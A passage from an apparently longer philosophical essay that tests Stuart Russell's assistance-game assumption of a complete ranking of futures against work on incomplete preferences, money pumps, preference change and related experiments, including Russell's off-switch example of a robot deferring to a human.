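However, a choice may not express a preference, even if every preference would show up in some choice. If Alice has to take one of two jobs, she will take one, whether or not she prefers it. A record of her choices could therefore include a choice for every pair of options even if her preferences had gaps. Including hypothetical choices also makes the theory harder to test, because nothing Alice does could refute a claim about what she would choose after watching two films that nobody can make.

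### Harsanyi's preference autonomy

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do for everyone affected, have often specified what the good is. Jeremy Bentham said it was happiness. John Stuart Mill valued intellectual pleasures far above mere sensations, and G. E. Moore wanted to maximize states of mind with intrinsic worth, such as the contemplation of beauty. Russell thinks philosophers don't need to specify this, and that AI researchers need to even less. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy is that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

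A ranking of futures suits this principle because it doesn't build in any view of what people should want. One person can put a life of self-denial at the top, and another can care more about her neighbors' welfare than her own. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but it could cook meat for meat-eating neighbors who borrowed it for a dinner party. Russell contrasts this with "nudges", which arrange people's options so that they make supposedly better choices, for instance about saving for retirement. He thinks nudges go against preference autonomy because each one depends on somebody's definition of a better life.

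Harsanyi himself made two exceptions. He proposed ignoring the preferences of people who want to harm others, and he accepted that short-term desires can contradict a person's "deeper preferences." The second exception needs care, because whoever decides which preferences are deeper could bring in their own idea of a good life.

Preference autonomy is about whose standard counts, and it applies even when that person's standard leaves some comparisons open. If Alice has no preference between two lives and a machine assumes she has one, the machine has in effect made up her mind for her. So the principle supports using Alice's own ranking, but it is also a reason not to assume that her ranking is complete.

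### Recognizing a catastrophe

The arguments so far support a wide scope for preferences and a distinction between preferences and everyday choices, but they give little reason to think that preferences are complete. Russell's fallback for preventing catastrophes is that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone spells it out, which doesn't require completeness.

This is a far weaker assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, of which 10 are catastrophic. A complete ordering must rank all 499,500 pairs. The fallback requires only that each of the 990 acceptable futures be better than each of the 10 catastrophic ones, which covers 9,900 pairs, or about 2%. A person could provide these rankings by saying whether each future is catastrophic. She could have preferential gaps between any two acceptable futures, or between any two catastrophic ones, and the assumption would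 still hold.

Even this version requires judging whole futures, because some catastrophes arrive gradually. Russell mentions E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people have become feeble because machines run their entire civilization. Readers can see that this future is bad, but people heading toward it might find each step convenient and approve them all if they judged them one at a time.

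However, the weaker assumption gives very little guidance on how to help. Every outcome of the paperclip game is acceptable, so if Robbie had only a list of catastrophic futures, he would have no reason to make 50 of each item instead of 90 staples. He would have no reason to spare the cat either, since cooking it is terrible for the family but not a catastrophe for humanity. The weaker assumption also doesn't determine how to act under uncertainty. If every available action carries some tiny risk of catastrophe, a machine needs a way to decide how much risk is worth taking for an ordinary benefit, and a list of catastrophic futures doesn't provide one.

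Russell wants more than the fallback provides. He says that human preferences have a much finer structure, which machines can "presumably" ascertain, though he admits that the details of how people want their lives to go are "much murkier." He also assumes that humans care about what happens, meaning that they have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about the future. Without this and some other assumptions, he says, "we might as well go home." Having such preferences requires more than being able to recognize a catastrophe, but less than having a complete ordering.

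### Rigid beams

Nobody has shown that people have a complete ordering of possible futures. Russell's best argument for assuming one anyway is an analogy with engineering. An engineer may begin an analysis by assuming that a beam is perfectly rigid, although no such beam exists, because this makes the forces on it easier to calculate. She can then check whether those forces would bend a real steel beam by more than a tiny amount. If they wouldn't, she can be reasonably confident that her results apply to the real structure.

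The same assumption can be disastrous for a beam heavily compressed from both ends. A slight bend increases the sideways forces, which bend the beam further, until it fails. A good engineer anticipates this and repeats the analysis with a flexible beam of stiffness K. That beam is imaginary too, because real ones have microscopic flaws that can grow into cracks. She keeps removing unrealistic assumptions until she is fairly confident that the remaining ones are true enough.

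Russell compares the assumption that humans are rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is rigid. He says that the rational human is probably a much worse approximation, and that AI researchers have very little experience with the assumptions behind their theorems. The comparison also applies to a complete ranking of futures, since he calls preferences an idealization too. But the engineer knows how stiff steel is, so she can estimate the error her assumption introduces. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how far people's preferences fall short of completeness.

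People can also make an assumption without noticing it. Russell describes security protocols that mathematicians had proved safe but that attackers defeated by listening to keyboards or measuring voltages on a power line. The proofs wrongly treated the computer as purely digital. Someone who models a person's wants with a utility function can just as easily assume completeness without noticing.

### Two kinds of idealization and one test

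The philosopher of science Michael Weisberg distinguishes several reasons for using false assumptions in his paper "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007). In what he calls Galilean idealization, scientists distort a problem to make it tractable and expect to remove the distortion when they have better methods. The rigid beam is an example. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the main causes of a phenomenon and have no plans to add the rest. For instance, a physicist can explain why squeezing a thin gas raises its pressure without mentioning collisions between its molecules, because the collisions make no difference to the result. (Weisberg's third kind is the use of several incompatible models of the same thing, as in weather forecasting.)

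Russell's use of the complete ordering looks Galilean, since he adopts it only "for now." Hadfield-Menell's account of the basic assistance game sounds more minimalist. He told Filan that he and his coauthors wanted to change the standard planning model as little as possible. He expects such models to be useful for identifying risks and research directions, but doesn't think building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

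On the Galilean reading, someone eventually has to build the model without the assumption and see how much changes, while on the minimalist reading, the assumption can stay forever if it isn't responsible for the results. Either way, a defender of the convention has to show that the useful results survive when the assumption is relaxed.

One of those results concerns whether a machine will let a person switch it off. In Russell's example, the machine, Robbie, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. He believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is worth +10 on average. Switching himself off is worth 0. He can also explain his plan and wait for her decision. There is a 40% chance that the booking is bad for Harriet, in which case she switches him off and gets 0. If it is good, she lets him go ahead, which is worth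 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Robbie does best to leave the decision to her.

This assumes that Harriet never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth. Robbie then loses some good bookings and makes some bad ones, which have an average value of −20, so waiting is worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

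This is still better than booking immediately as long as Harriet is wrong less than about 31% of the time. Like the engineer's check on the steel beam, the calculation shows how false the assumption can be before the conclusion fails. More generally, Russell reports that the insights from his theorems still hold when people behave somewhat randomly, though he says it is far from clear what happens with the other complexities of real people.

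Allowing for randomness in Harriet's answers relaxes the assumption that she acts on her preferences, but the assumption that she has them remains, because the booking still has a definite value to her even when she gives the wrong answer. If she has a preferential gap between going to the hotel and staying at home, the booking may have no definite value for Robbie to be uncertain about, and he can't infer from her permission to go ahead that she prefers the hotel. To pass the test, a defender has to show that Robbie should still wait for her answer in that case, and explain what he should conclude from it.

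## The objection that some futures cannot be ranked

A defender of the whole-future convention might doubt that anyone has preferential gaps. Perhaps people who can't choose between two options like them equally, in which case a complete ordering describes their preferences. Philosophers have a test for distinguishing a preferential gap from equal preference.

### A thousand dollars to stay

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to emigrate. If she stays, she keeps her political freedom but runs a severe risk of poverty. If she leaves, she will be materially secure in a country without political freedom. Suppose that after months of thought she prefers neither, and then somebody offers her $1,000 to stay. If she had been indifferent, the money would be enough to make her stay. But it's easy to believe that she would still be just as torn about leaving, even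 though she would rather stay with the $1,000 than without it, and in that case she wasn't indifferent.

This is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took the pattern to be the mark of incommensurable options, and Ruth Chang later made the argument central to the debate. The argument's premise is that if a person is indifferent between two options, improving one makes her prefer it to the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker for whom this fails. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can tell three from one and prefers three. She is indifferent between the one-lump and two-lump cups, and stays indifferent when the one-lump cup is improved to three lumps. Her inability to taste small differences explains the pattern without any gap in her ranking.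 The emigrant's case is different because she can easily tell the two countries apart.

Some people worry that gaps in a ranking would make rational choice impossible. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences, and concludes that they need not threaten rational choice.

### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

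Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. They mostly discuss which option is better rather than which one a person prefers, but it is fairly easy to apply their views to preferences.

Raz thinks the two options are incomparable. Neither is better and they aren't equally good, so the chooser's reasons don't settle the choice and she may pick either.

Chang thinks the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement to one wouldn't change that. She then imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, followed by a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang argues that a slight improvement in one respect can't turn a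 comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

John Broome uses a similar series to reach a different conclusion in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997). Suppose the payment for staying rises from zero to a million dollars in small steps. At some point staying becomes clearly better, but nobody can say exactly where. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the middle of the series, as "bald" is vague for some heads, so it is neither true nor false there that staying is better. He argues that the series cannot also contain a zone with blurred edges where it is false that either option is better. At the upper edge of such a zone, it would be false that leaving is better but not false that staying is, and he thinks this asymmetry is enough to make staying better. Critics have disputed that step.

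Vagueness is the closest of the three views to the whole-future convention, because it allows many ways of making the emigrant's preferences precise, each a complete ordering. But none of these orderings is the correct one, so a machine couldn't single one out by collecting more evidence.

### A set of utility functions

The economist Robert Aumann removed completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed the theory further in 2004. The theory represents a person's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) states the rule that she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. If the functions rank the two options differently, she has a preferential gap.

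The emigrant might have two functions, one giving more weight to freedom and the other to security.

| Future | Freedom counts more | Security counts more |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 4 |
| Stay with $1,000 | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| Leave | 4 | 10 |

Staying with the $1,000 has a higher number than staying without it in both columns, so she prefers it. Leaving has a lower number than either in one column and a higher number in the other, so she doesn't rank it against either. A single function can't reproduce this, because it would have to give staying and leaving the same number, and staying with the $1,000 would then rank above leaving.

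If every further $1,000 adds another 0.1 in both columns, she prefers to stay once the payment exceeds $60,000. So despite the gap, she still accepts some trade-offs between freedom and money.

Her two functions are easy to confuse with a machine's uncertainty about her utility function in an assistance game. Suppose the machine, Robbie, gives each column a 50% chance of being her one true utility function. He calculates that staying and leaving both average 7 and that staying with $1,000 averages 7.1, so he concludes that she should take the money and stay. To represent her correctly, he would need a hypothesis that both functions are hers.

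Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention scoring each option with a vector or an interval instead of a single number, but intervals can lose information. Suppose staying scores from 4 to 10, and staying with the $1,000 scores from 4.1 to 10.1. If a modeler counts one option as preferred only when its whole interval is higher, the model no longer shows that the emigrant prefers staying with the money to staying without it.

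### Take the sugar

Caspar Hare's paper "Take the Sugar" (2010) raises a puzzle about gambles whose outcomes a person can't rank. Suppose the emigrant must choose between two sealed envelopes, one containing a future in which she stays and the other a future in which she leaves. A fair coin determined which envelope holds which future, and she doesn't know how it landed. Someone then clips $1,000 to the right-hand envelope. Hare asks whether she should choose that one.

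It seems obvious that she should, since both envelopes offer the same chances and the right-hand one comes with $1,000. But if the coin put leaving in the right-hand envelope, she is choosing between leaving with $1,000 and staying, and she has no preference between those. If it put staying there, she is choosing between staying with $1,000 and leaving, and again she has no preference. So she knows that, however the coin landed, she wouldn't prefer the right-hand envelope if she could see inside.

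Hare concludes that she should take the money. The set of utility functions gives the same answer, because the left-hand envelope has an expected utility of 7 under each function and the right-hand one has 7.1. An assistant can therefore give clear advice about a gamble even when it has none to give about the prizes. It can't rely on asking what she would want if she knew all the facts, because in this case she would have no preference.

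### Can a trader exploit someone with gaps?

People may be unable to rank some futures, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) quotes his remark that completeness, unlike the other axioms, is hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose. The main argument for requiring completeness is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own standards.

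The simplest version has three steps.

1. The emigrant has the option of staying with $1,000.
2. A trader offers to swap it for leaving. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.
3. The trader then offers to swap leaving for staying without the money. Again she may accept.

She has lost $1,000 and gained nothing. But her preferences don't require her to accept both swaps, so the argument shows only that she might.

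Gustafsson constructs a stronger version, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the person is supposed to be rationally required to lose money. In the emigrant's case, it consists of four offers. She knows about all four in advance but receives each one only if she turns down those before it.

1. Pay $1 and stay.
2. Pay $2 and stay.
3. Leave for free.
4. Choose between staying for free and paying $1 to leave.

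She reasons backward from the last offer, where she has no preference and so might choose either option. If she turns down the third offer, to leave for free, she might therefore end up paying $1 to leave, which is worse, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to leaving for free. Gustafsson's precautionary principle requires her to accept an offer in such a case, so she would leave. The second offer is then a choice between paying $2 to stay and leaving for free, and she might do either. So if she turns down the first offer, to stay for $1, she might end up paying $2 to stay, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to staying for $1. She therefore pays the dollar, although she could have stayed for free. Gustafsson adds that a trader could repeat the scheme to extract a ruinous sum.

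The obvious weakness is the assumption that she might pay $1 to leave after turning down the chance to leave for free. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a rule that prevents this by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Someone who follows it makes the first swap in the simple pump but refuses the second, because she has already given up something better, staying with $1,000. In Gustafsson's version, she knows she will stay for free if she reaches the last offer. Turning down the first offer can then lead only to staying for free, which is better than paying $1 to stay, or to leaving for free, which is no worse than paying $1 to stay. Even by precautionary reasoning, she should keep her dollar. Petersen (2023) turned the idea into a formal rule for choosing over time and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from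 money pumps.

Gustafsson excludes this rule by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what a person can still get from there. Suppose two people with the same preferences face the fourth offer, but only one of them has turned down free departure. Thornley's rule forbids the one who turned it down from paying $1 to leave, but allows the other to pay. Defenders of separability find this difference hard to justify, since neither person can still leave for free. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead think the rule's success is a reason to doubt separability. This seems right, at least for the emigrant, because remembering what she turned down has no downside for her and stops her from wasting money.

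Some critics say that a person who follows the rule has in effect gained the preference she lacked. Once she has given up staying with $1,000 in order to leave, she won't switch to staying without the money, just as if she preferred leaving. Thornley replies that the rule never requires her to change her preferences or act against them. If she had first been offered a choice between leaving and staying without the money, she could have chosen either. A machine given only her refusal as evidence could easily infer a preference she doesn't have.

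Suppose, though, that Gustafsson is right and rationality requires completeness. He thinks a person needs only to be disposed to rank options when she compares them, as a calculator works out sums when somebody enters them. She doesn't have to store a ranking of every pair. But the emigrant has compared her options and reached no ranking. If that makes her irrational, it doesn't determine whether she should put freedom or security first, so it gives a machine trying to learn her ranking no further information.

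### Gaps and cycles

Russell's pizza customer, whose preferences run in a circle, has a different problem. If she pays a cent for each swap, she can go from pineapple to plain to sausage and back to pineapple, ending up three cents poorer. She wants each of these swaps, whereas the emigrant merely doesn't object to hers.

Russell advises satisfying the consistent part of a person's preferences. Following this advice would at least get the customer a pizza. It helps the emigrant much less, because all her preferences are already consistent, and an assistant could respect every one of them and still not know whether to book her a flight.

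An observer can also mistake a gap in someone's ranking for a cycle in their preferences. If the emigrant must answer every question, she might choose staying over leaving, leaving over staying with $1,000, and staying with $1,000 over staying without it. These answers form a cycle, but only the last expresses a preference, because she does not rank leaving against either version of staying.

### What the experiments found

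Economists have trouble detecting gaps in a person's ranking because people in experiments usually have to choose something. Cettolin and Riedl let participants leave the choice to a fair random device. In each of 21 decisions, participants could choose one of two urns or let the device choose for them. Each urn contained 100 red and black balls, and participants won €15 if a ball of their color came out. They knew the mix in one urn, which changed by five balls at a time, but not the mix in the other, which stayed the same.

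Someone who gives the unknown urn a single definite value can be indifferent at only one point, so under most standard theories she should use the random device at most once. In the 2015 analysis, 48% of participants used it more than once. That analysis included only 35 people because the researchers excluded 20 others who had made plainly bad choices, but including them gave similar results. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50, only 10% used the device more than once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the repeated use.

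Some participants might simply have liked randomizing. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. About half of the participants who showed the pattern fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a preference for randomizing, and the rest fitted both. Roughly a quarter of all participants were therefore clear cases of incompleteness.

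These results support the objection less than they appear to. The participants presumably all preferred €15 to nothing. According to Cettolin and Riedl, the participants couldn't rank the urns because they had no precise belief about the odds, whereas the emigrant's difficulty is with the outcomes themselves.

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to separate these sources. Their 639 online participants compared gambles such as one that paid $14 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, they could rank one gamble higher, rank both the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm used their answers to predict which gamble they would prefer in a new pair, and their payment could depend on that prediction. The algorithm ignored comparisons where they said they didn't know, so they had a reason not to guess.

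In all, 39% of participants reported at least one gap. They did so in an average of 3.3 of the 50 comparisons, so gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Imprecise beliefs didn't seem to be the main cause. Among participants who were certain of their estimate of the odds, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who weren't. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact odds, about as many reported gaps as before. They conclude that most of the gaps came from imprecise attitudes to risk.

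When the same participants made the comparisons without the options to report a gap or indifference, their choices violated transitivity far more often. Gaps and indifference explained about a third of the violations, which is consistent with the idea that forced answers can make a gap look like a cycle. About 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as further, unreported incompleteness, but ordinary mistakes could also produce reversals.

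Other experiments suggest the same thing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that, for most people who put off choices, transitive but incomplete preferences explain their behavior better than the standard model does. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found choices that even flexible models with complete preferences often couldn't explain.

Nobody has run such an experiment on whole lives. Nielsen and Rigotti think that complete preferences are a good approximation for simple gambles, but when they made the gambles more complicated and ambiguous, the proportion of people reporting a gap rose from 39% to 76%. Lives are far more complicated than any of these gambles, so gaps between them are probably at least as common.

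### Gaps and unresolved uncertainty

A defender can reply that people may have a ranking without knowing what it is. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had reported gaps, 75% said that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and 17% said that they didn't know how to compare them. The more common answer is what someone with an undiscovered preference would say. The emigrant, like Russell's Alice, may be unsure how she would cope with poverty or censorship.

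Uncertainty explains her hesitation, but it's harder to see how it explains her response to the $1,000. If she averaged over her uncertainty as Robbie did, she would get 7 for staying, 7 for leaving and 7.1 for staying with the money, so she would prefer to stay with the money. The defender has to say that she can't calculate that precisely. Similarly, if two large jars of coins look about equally full, adding one coin to the left-hand jar doesn't help anyone see which holds more, although there is a definite answer.

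The small-improvement argument therefore rules out indifference, but the person may still have a preference they don't know about. Somebody could settle the question about the jars by counting the coins. Nobody knows of a similar procedure for comparing freedom with security, and the experiments can't distinguish a person who has no preference from one who has a preference but can't identify it.

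### What an assistant can do at a gap

An assistant may have to act before anyone settles this, but it can still rule out some options. If the emigrant can stay either with or without the $1,000, it should claim the money. More generally, it should never choose an option when she prefers another that is available. It can ask her about the remaining options, keep them open, or pick one.

Asking the emigrant works well if she is uncertain, since new information might show her which future she prefers. It helps if the assistant knows why each option appeals to her. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, complain that preference orderings record what people rank higher but not why. An assistant that knew her reasons could describe how each country would affect what she cares about, even though it couldn't tell her which is better. If her ranking has a real gap, her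 answer is a decision rather than a report of an existing preference. The assistant should carry out that decision without concluding that she values security over freedom in general.

Keeping both options open might mean renewing her visa while she thinks. Suppose this costs $500, or 0.05 under each function, and she later comes to favor one function and acts on it. Waiting then gives her 9.95 whichever function she settles on, while staying now gives her 10 under one and 4 under the other. Waiting seems much better overall, but it scores slightly lower under the first function, so it fails the rule that an option must score higher under every function. To justify waiting, a designer has to add another principle, such as avoiding the largest possible loss. Choosing now could cost her the equivalent of $60,000, while waiting costs $500. If she never settles on either function, however, renewing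 the visa every year wastes money.

Picking is reasonable when little is at stake or time runs out. An assistant that picks should remember what it has already given up, or it could pay to prepare for emigration one month and pay to undo the preparations the next. It should also avoid always picking the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people toward particular careers or kinds of society because designers programmed the systems to treat those as best. Choosing at random would avoid a consistent bias, but few people would want their assistant to decide at random that they should emigrate. For a choice this large, the assistant should wait for the person's answer because the decision is theirs. Robbie had a different reason to wait in the hotel example, because he would learn from Harriet's answer whether the booking was good for her.

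## The objection that preferences form and change over time

An assistant that waits for the emigrant's answer may get a different one depending on when it asks. Suppose that at 30 she ranks a certain life abroad above a certain life at home, and that at 60, after watching the same two films, she reverses the ranking. She has no preferential gap at either age, and both rankings could be complete and transitive despite conflicting with each other.

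A ranking of whole futures therefore needs a date, which the assistance games described so far leave out because they keep θ fixed. Describing the futures more fully doesn't settle which of the woman's two rankings the assistant should serve. Her ranking at 30 may already allow for changes in what she wants, as a defender of the convention can point out, because it covers everything that will happen to her, including those changes. But her ranking at 60 covers the same futures, including everything she wanted at 30.

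### Preference update and preference change

Russell separates two things that people call a change of preference. In a preference update, someone learns more about what she already prefers. If Russell tasted durian for the first time and loved it, he would count that as an update. In a preference change, the person's preferences themselves become different.

Some preferences only appear to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines enjoying lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. On both days he would prefer a week with sorbet on Monday and ice cream on Friday to a week with the two swapped, so his ranking of whole weeks stays the same. Ranking whole futures handles such cases well.

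Behavior often doesn't reveal which of these has happened. Someone who stops ordering meat may have learned how farms treat animals, noticed that she never much liked steak, or come to care more about animals. Only the last is a preference change, but she orders the same food in all three cases.

According to Russell, genuine changes in preference raise two problems: which ranking should govern when the earlier and later ones conflict, and why anyone would accept such a change. Suppose Harriet prefers A to B, and some experience would make her prefer B to A. After the experience she would choose B, which she now ranks below A, so her present ranking gives her a reason to avoid the experience.

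### Four answers to one career choice

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job suits her as she is. Police work would frustrate her at first. But people tend to absorb the values of their jobs, so she expects that she would come to value conformity much more, and that police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

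Pettigrew doesn't give figures for this part of the story, so suppose the scores are as follows. In the police column, the later scores are the ones she gives after joining the police, and by retirement she has recovered some of her taste for independence. In the conservation column, her values never change.

| Who scores the future | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 4 | 8 |
| Aneri in mid-career | 9 | 8 |
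| Aneri in retirement | 5 | 8 |
| Equal weight to each | 6 | 8 |

If she decides by her present ranking, she should choose conservation. But if she always decided this way, she could never have a good reason to outgrow the values she happens to have, which Pettigrew considers a kind of parochialism.

If each career should be judged by the self who would live it, Aneri should join the police, because she would rate that life 9 as a police officer and would rate conservation 8 as a conservation officer. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to give up one's values for new ones. A single extra point of satisfaction afterwards would justify any change, however drastic, and it's hard to see what valuing something would mean for a person who decided like that. There is also no single later self to consult, since the two scores come from different possible Aneris, only one of whom will exist.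 If Aneri the police officer would give conservation only a 3 in mid-career, then each possible mid-career Aneri prefers the life she got, and a rule of doing whatever that self will approve of allows both careers.

If we go by her preferences looking back from retirement, conservation scores higher, by 8 to 5, but again the two scores come from different women. In other cases, judging by hindsight gives no answer or a bad one. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards above what the novel achieves, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards won't change and she'll wish she had. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. In three months the risk will be gone, so it seems clear that she should wait.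 But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap them for any other, and so she'll be glad she didn't wait.

Pettigrew's own answer is that the chooser should use her present beliefs about what will happen, but score each outcome by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. A later summary, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, compares a person to a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. With equal weights, Aneri should choose conservation. If her mid-career self gets weight w and the other two share the rest equally, police work scores 4.5 + 4.5w, which is more than conservation's 8 only if w is above about 78%.

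Besides setting the weights, the chooser has to put her selves' utilities on a common scale, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the scale of each utility function open. Doubling all the police officer's numbers would represent the officer's values equally well, but police work would then average 9 and beat conservation. Pettigrew compares averaging utilities without a common scale to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit, and he examines several ways of putting the selves on the same scale. He also says that the chooser must describe outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of her selves will care about, which comes close to describing a whole future. So his method still ranks futures, but it replaces the person's own ranking with one calculated from those of her many selves.

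A defender of the convention might say that no calculation is needed, because Aneri's present ranking already reflects how much she cares about her later selves. Pettigrew concedes that this would be right if utilities only summarized preferences. He rejects the reply because he thinks people have real values that change, and must work out how to combine them before they have a preference to summarize. Russell can accept the reply more easily, since he ties preferences to choices. But then each ranking applies only while Aneri holds it, and an assistant making a plan that lasts for years has to decide how long her present ranking should count.

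### Ulysses, a pledge and an advance directive

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. When the song began, he begged them to untie him. Nearly everyone thinks the crew were right to refuse. The Ulysses who sailed on afterwards would agree with the one who gave the original order, and he wanted to be freed only while the song lasted. Almost any weighted average of his preferences over time would therefore favor keeping him tied, so the verdict doesn't depend on giving his earlier preferences priority.

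Pettigrew's example of Fernando is a harder case. If Fernando makes a binding pledge now, his pension scheme will give 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this, but he knows that by retirement he'll prefer to give the money to his children. That later preference isn't the result of a passing enchantment, and he may hold it for decades. An assistant that helps him sign favors his current preference over his later one because he happens to be giving instructions now.

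The same conflict arises in practice with advance directives, in which people say what medical treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy her days. He supposes that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thinks doctors should honor it, because people have an interest in the shape of their whole lives, which Margo can no longer judge. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should be guided by the patient's current interests. Because of her illness, Margo could be said to have lost the ability to rank lives rather than to have changed her ranking. Russell sets such cases aside and asks about patients whose minds are intact but whose preferences about treatment shift dramatically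 once they are seriously ill. A patient who can still make decisions can generally revoke her directive, so in that case her later preference prevails.

### Transformative choices and aspiration

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices that change the chooser. Its main examples are becoming a parent and, in an imaginary case, becoming a vampire. Paul argues that nobody knows what such an experience is like until she has gone through it, and that it may change what she cares about most. The prospective parent can't place the outcome in her present ranking because she can't imagine it well enough. Paul suggests that she might instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

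One response is to treat this ignorance like any other uncertainty about the future. The prospective parent can ask other parents, estimate how likely she is to end up with each possible set of values, and average over them as Robbie does. Paul finds something inauthentic about basing one of life's most personal choices on other people's testimony. An assistant could accept the probabilities and still ask whether its user wants to decide that way.

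The film test may not avoid Paul's difficulty, even though it supplies the missing experience. For a transformative choice, it could produce the viewer's later ranking instead of the present one it was meant to find. If a film of parenthood is detailed enough to show her what it's like to love her own child, watching it may change her as parenthood itself would, and her verdict afterwards might be that of a parent. If the film has too little detail to change her, it may also have too little to inform her.

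Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values gradually and deliberately. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, and she might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. Her present tastes don't justify the effort, but Callard says she acts on a reason that she understands only partly and expects to understand better.

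This answers Russell's question about why anyone would accept a change. The student regards her present ranking as unfinished and treats her later one as an improvement. Russell could reply that she already prefers futures in which she loves music, so the class merely helps her satisfy an existing preference. That explains why she enrolls, but it explains less well how much she should give up for music or which music she should end up loving, because she hopes the class will teach her those things. An assistant that served only her existing tastes might find her an easier class.

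### Two selves in cold water

A person can also disagree with herself about an experience that is already over. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a replication.

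The students had rated their discomfort throughout each trial on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it fell by about 2.7 over the long trial's extra half-minute. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by a pattern they had found before, in which people judge an episode by its worst and last moments and largely neglect how long it lasted. Averaging those two moments gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The 11 students whose discomfort hardly fell at the end split almost evenly in their choice, as the pattern predicts.

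In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman described people as having an experiencing self, who lives through each moment, and a remembering self, who keeps the memories and makes the decisions. On this view the two selves have different interests, and an assistant has to choose whose to serve. The 1993 paper describes the choice of the long trial more simply, as a mistake. Most of the students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although on average they knew that it had lasted longer. In their comments, none of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and his colleagues also doubt that anyone who chose the long trial would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds in the water in order to stay in for 30 more.

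If the students made a memory error, an assistant could tell them that the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, and then ask them to choose again. If they switched to the short trial, that would be a preference update. The experimenters didn't try this, so the results can't settle the dispute, but the students' false answers about overall discomfort make a memory error the more likely explanation.

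The same paper gives a medical case where correcting the facts may not be enough. A doctor could add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure to leave the patient with a better memory of it. Few patients would agree to this beforehand, but those who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues say there may be no simple answer about which preference has authority. But a whole future includes its memories, so a patient could knowingly accept an extra minute of mild pain for a memory that troubles her less for years. That choice would involve neither an error nor a conflict between two selves. The experiment gives much more reason to doubt that a ranking can be inferred from people's choices than to doubt that one exists.

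### When the assistant can change the preferences

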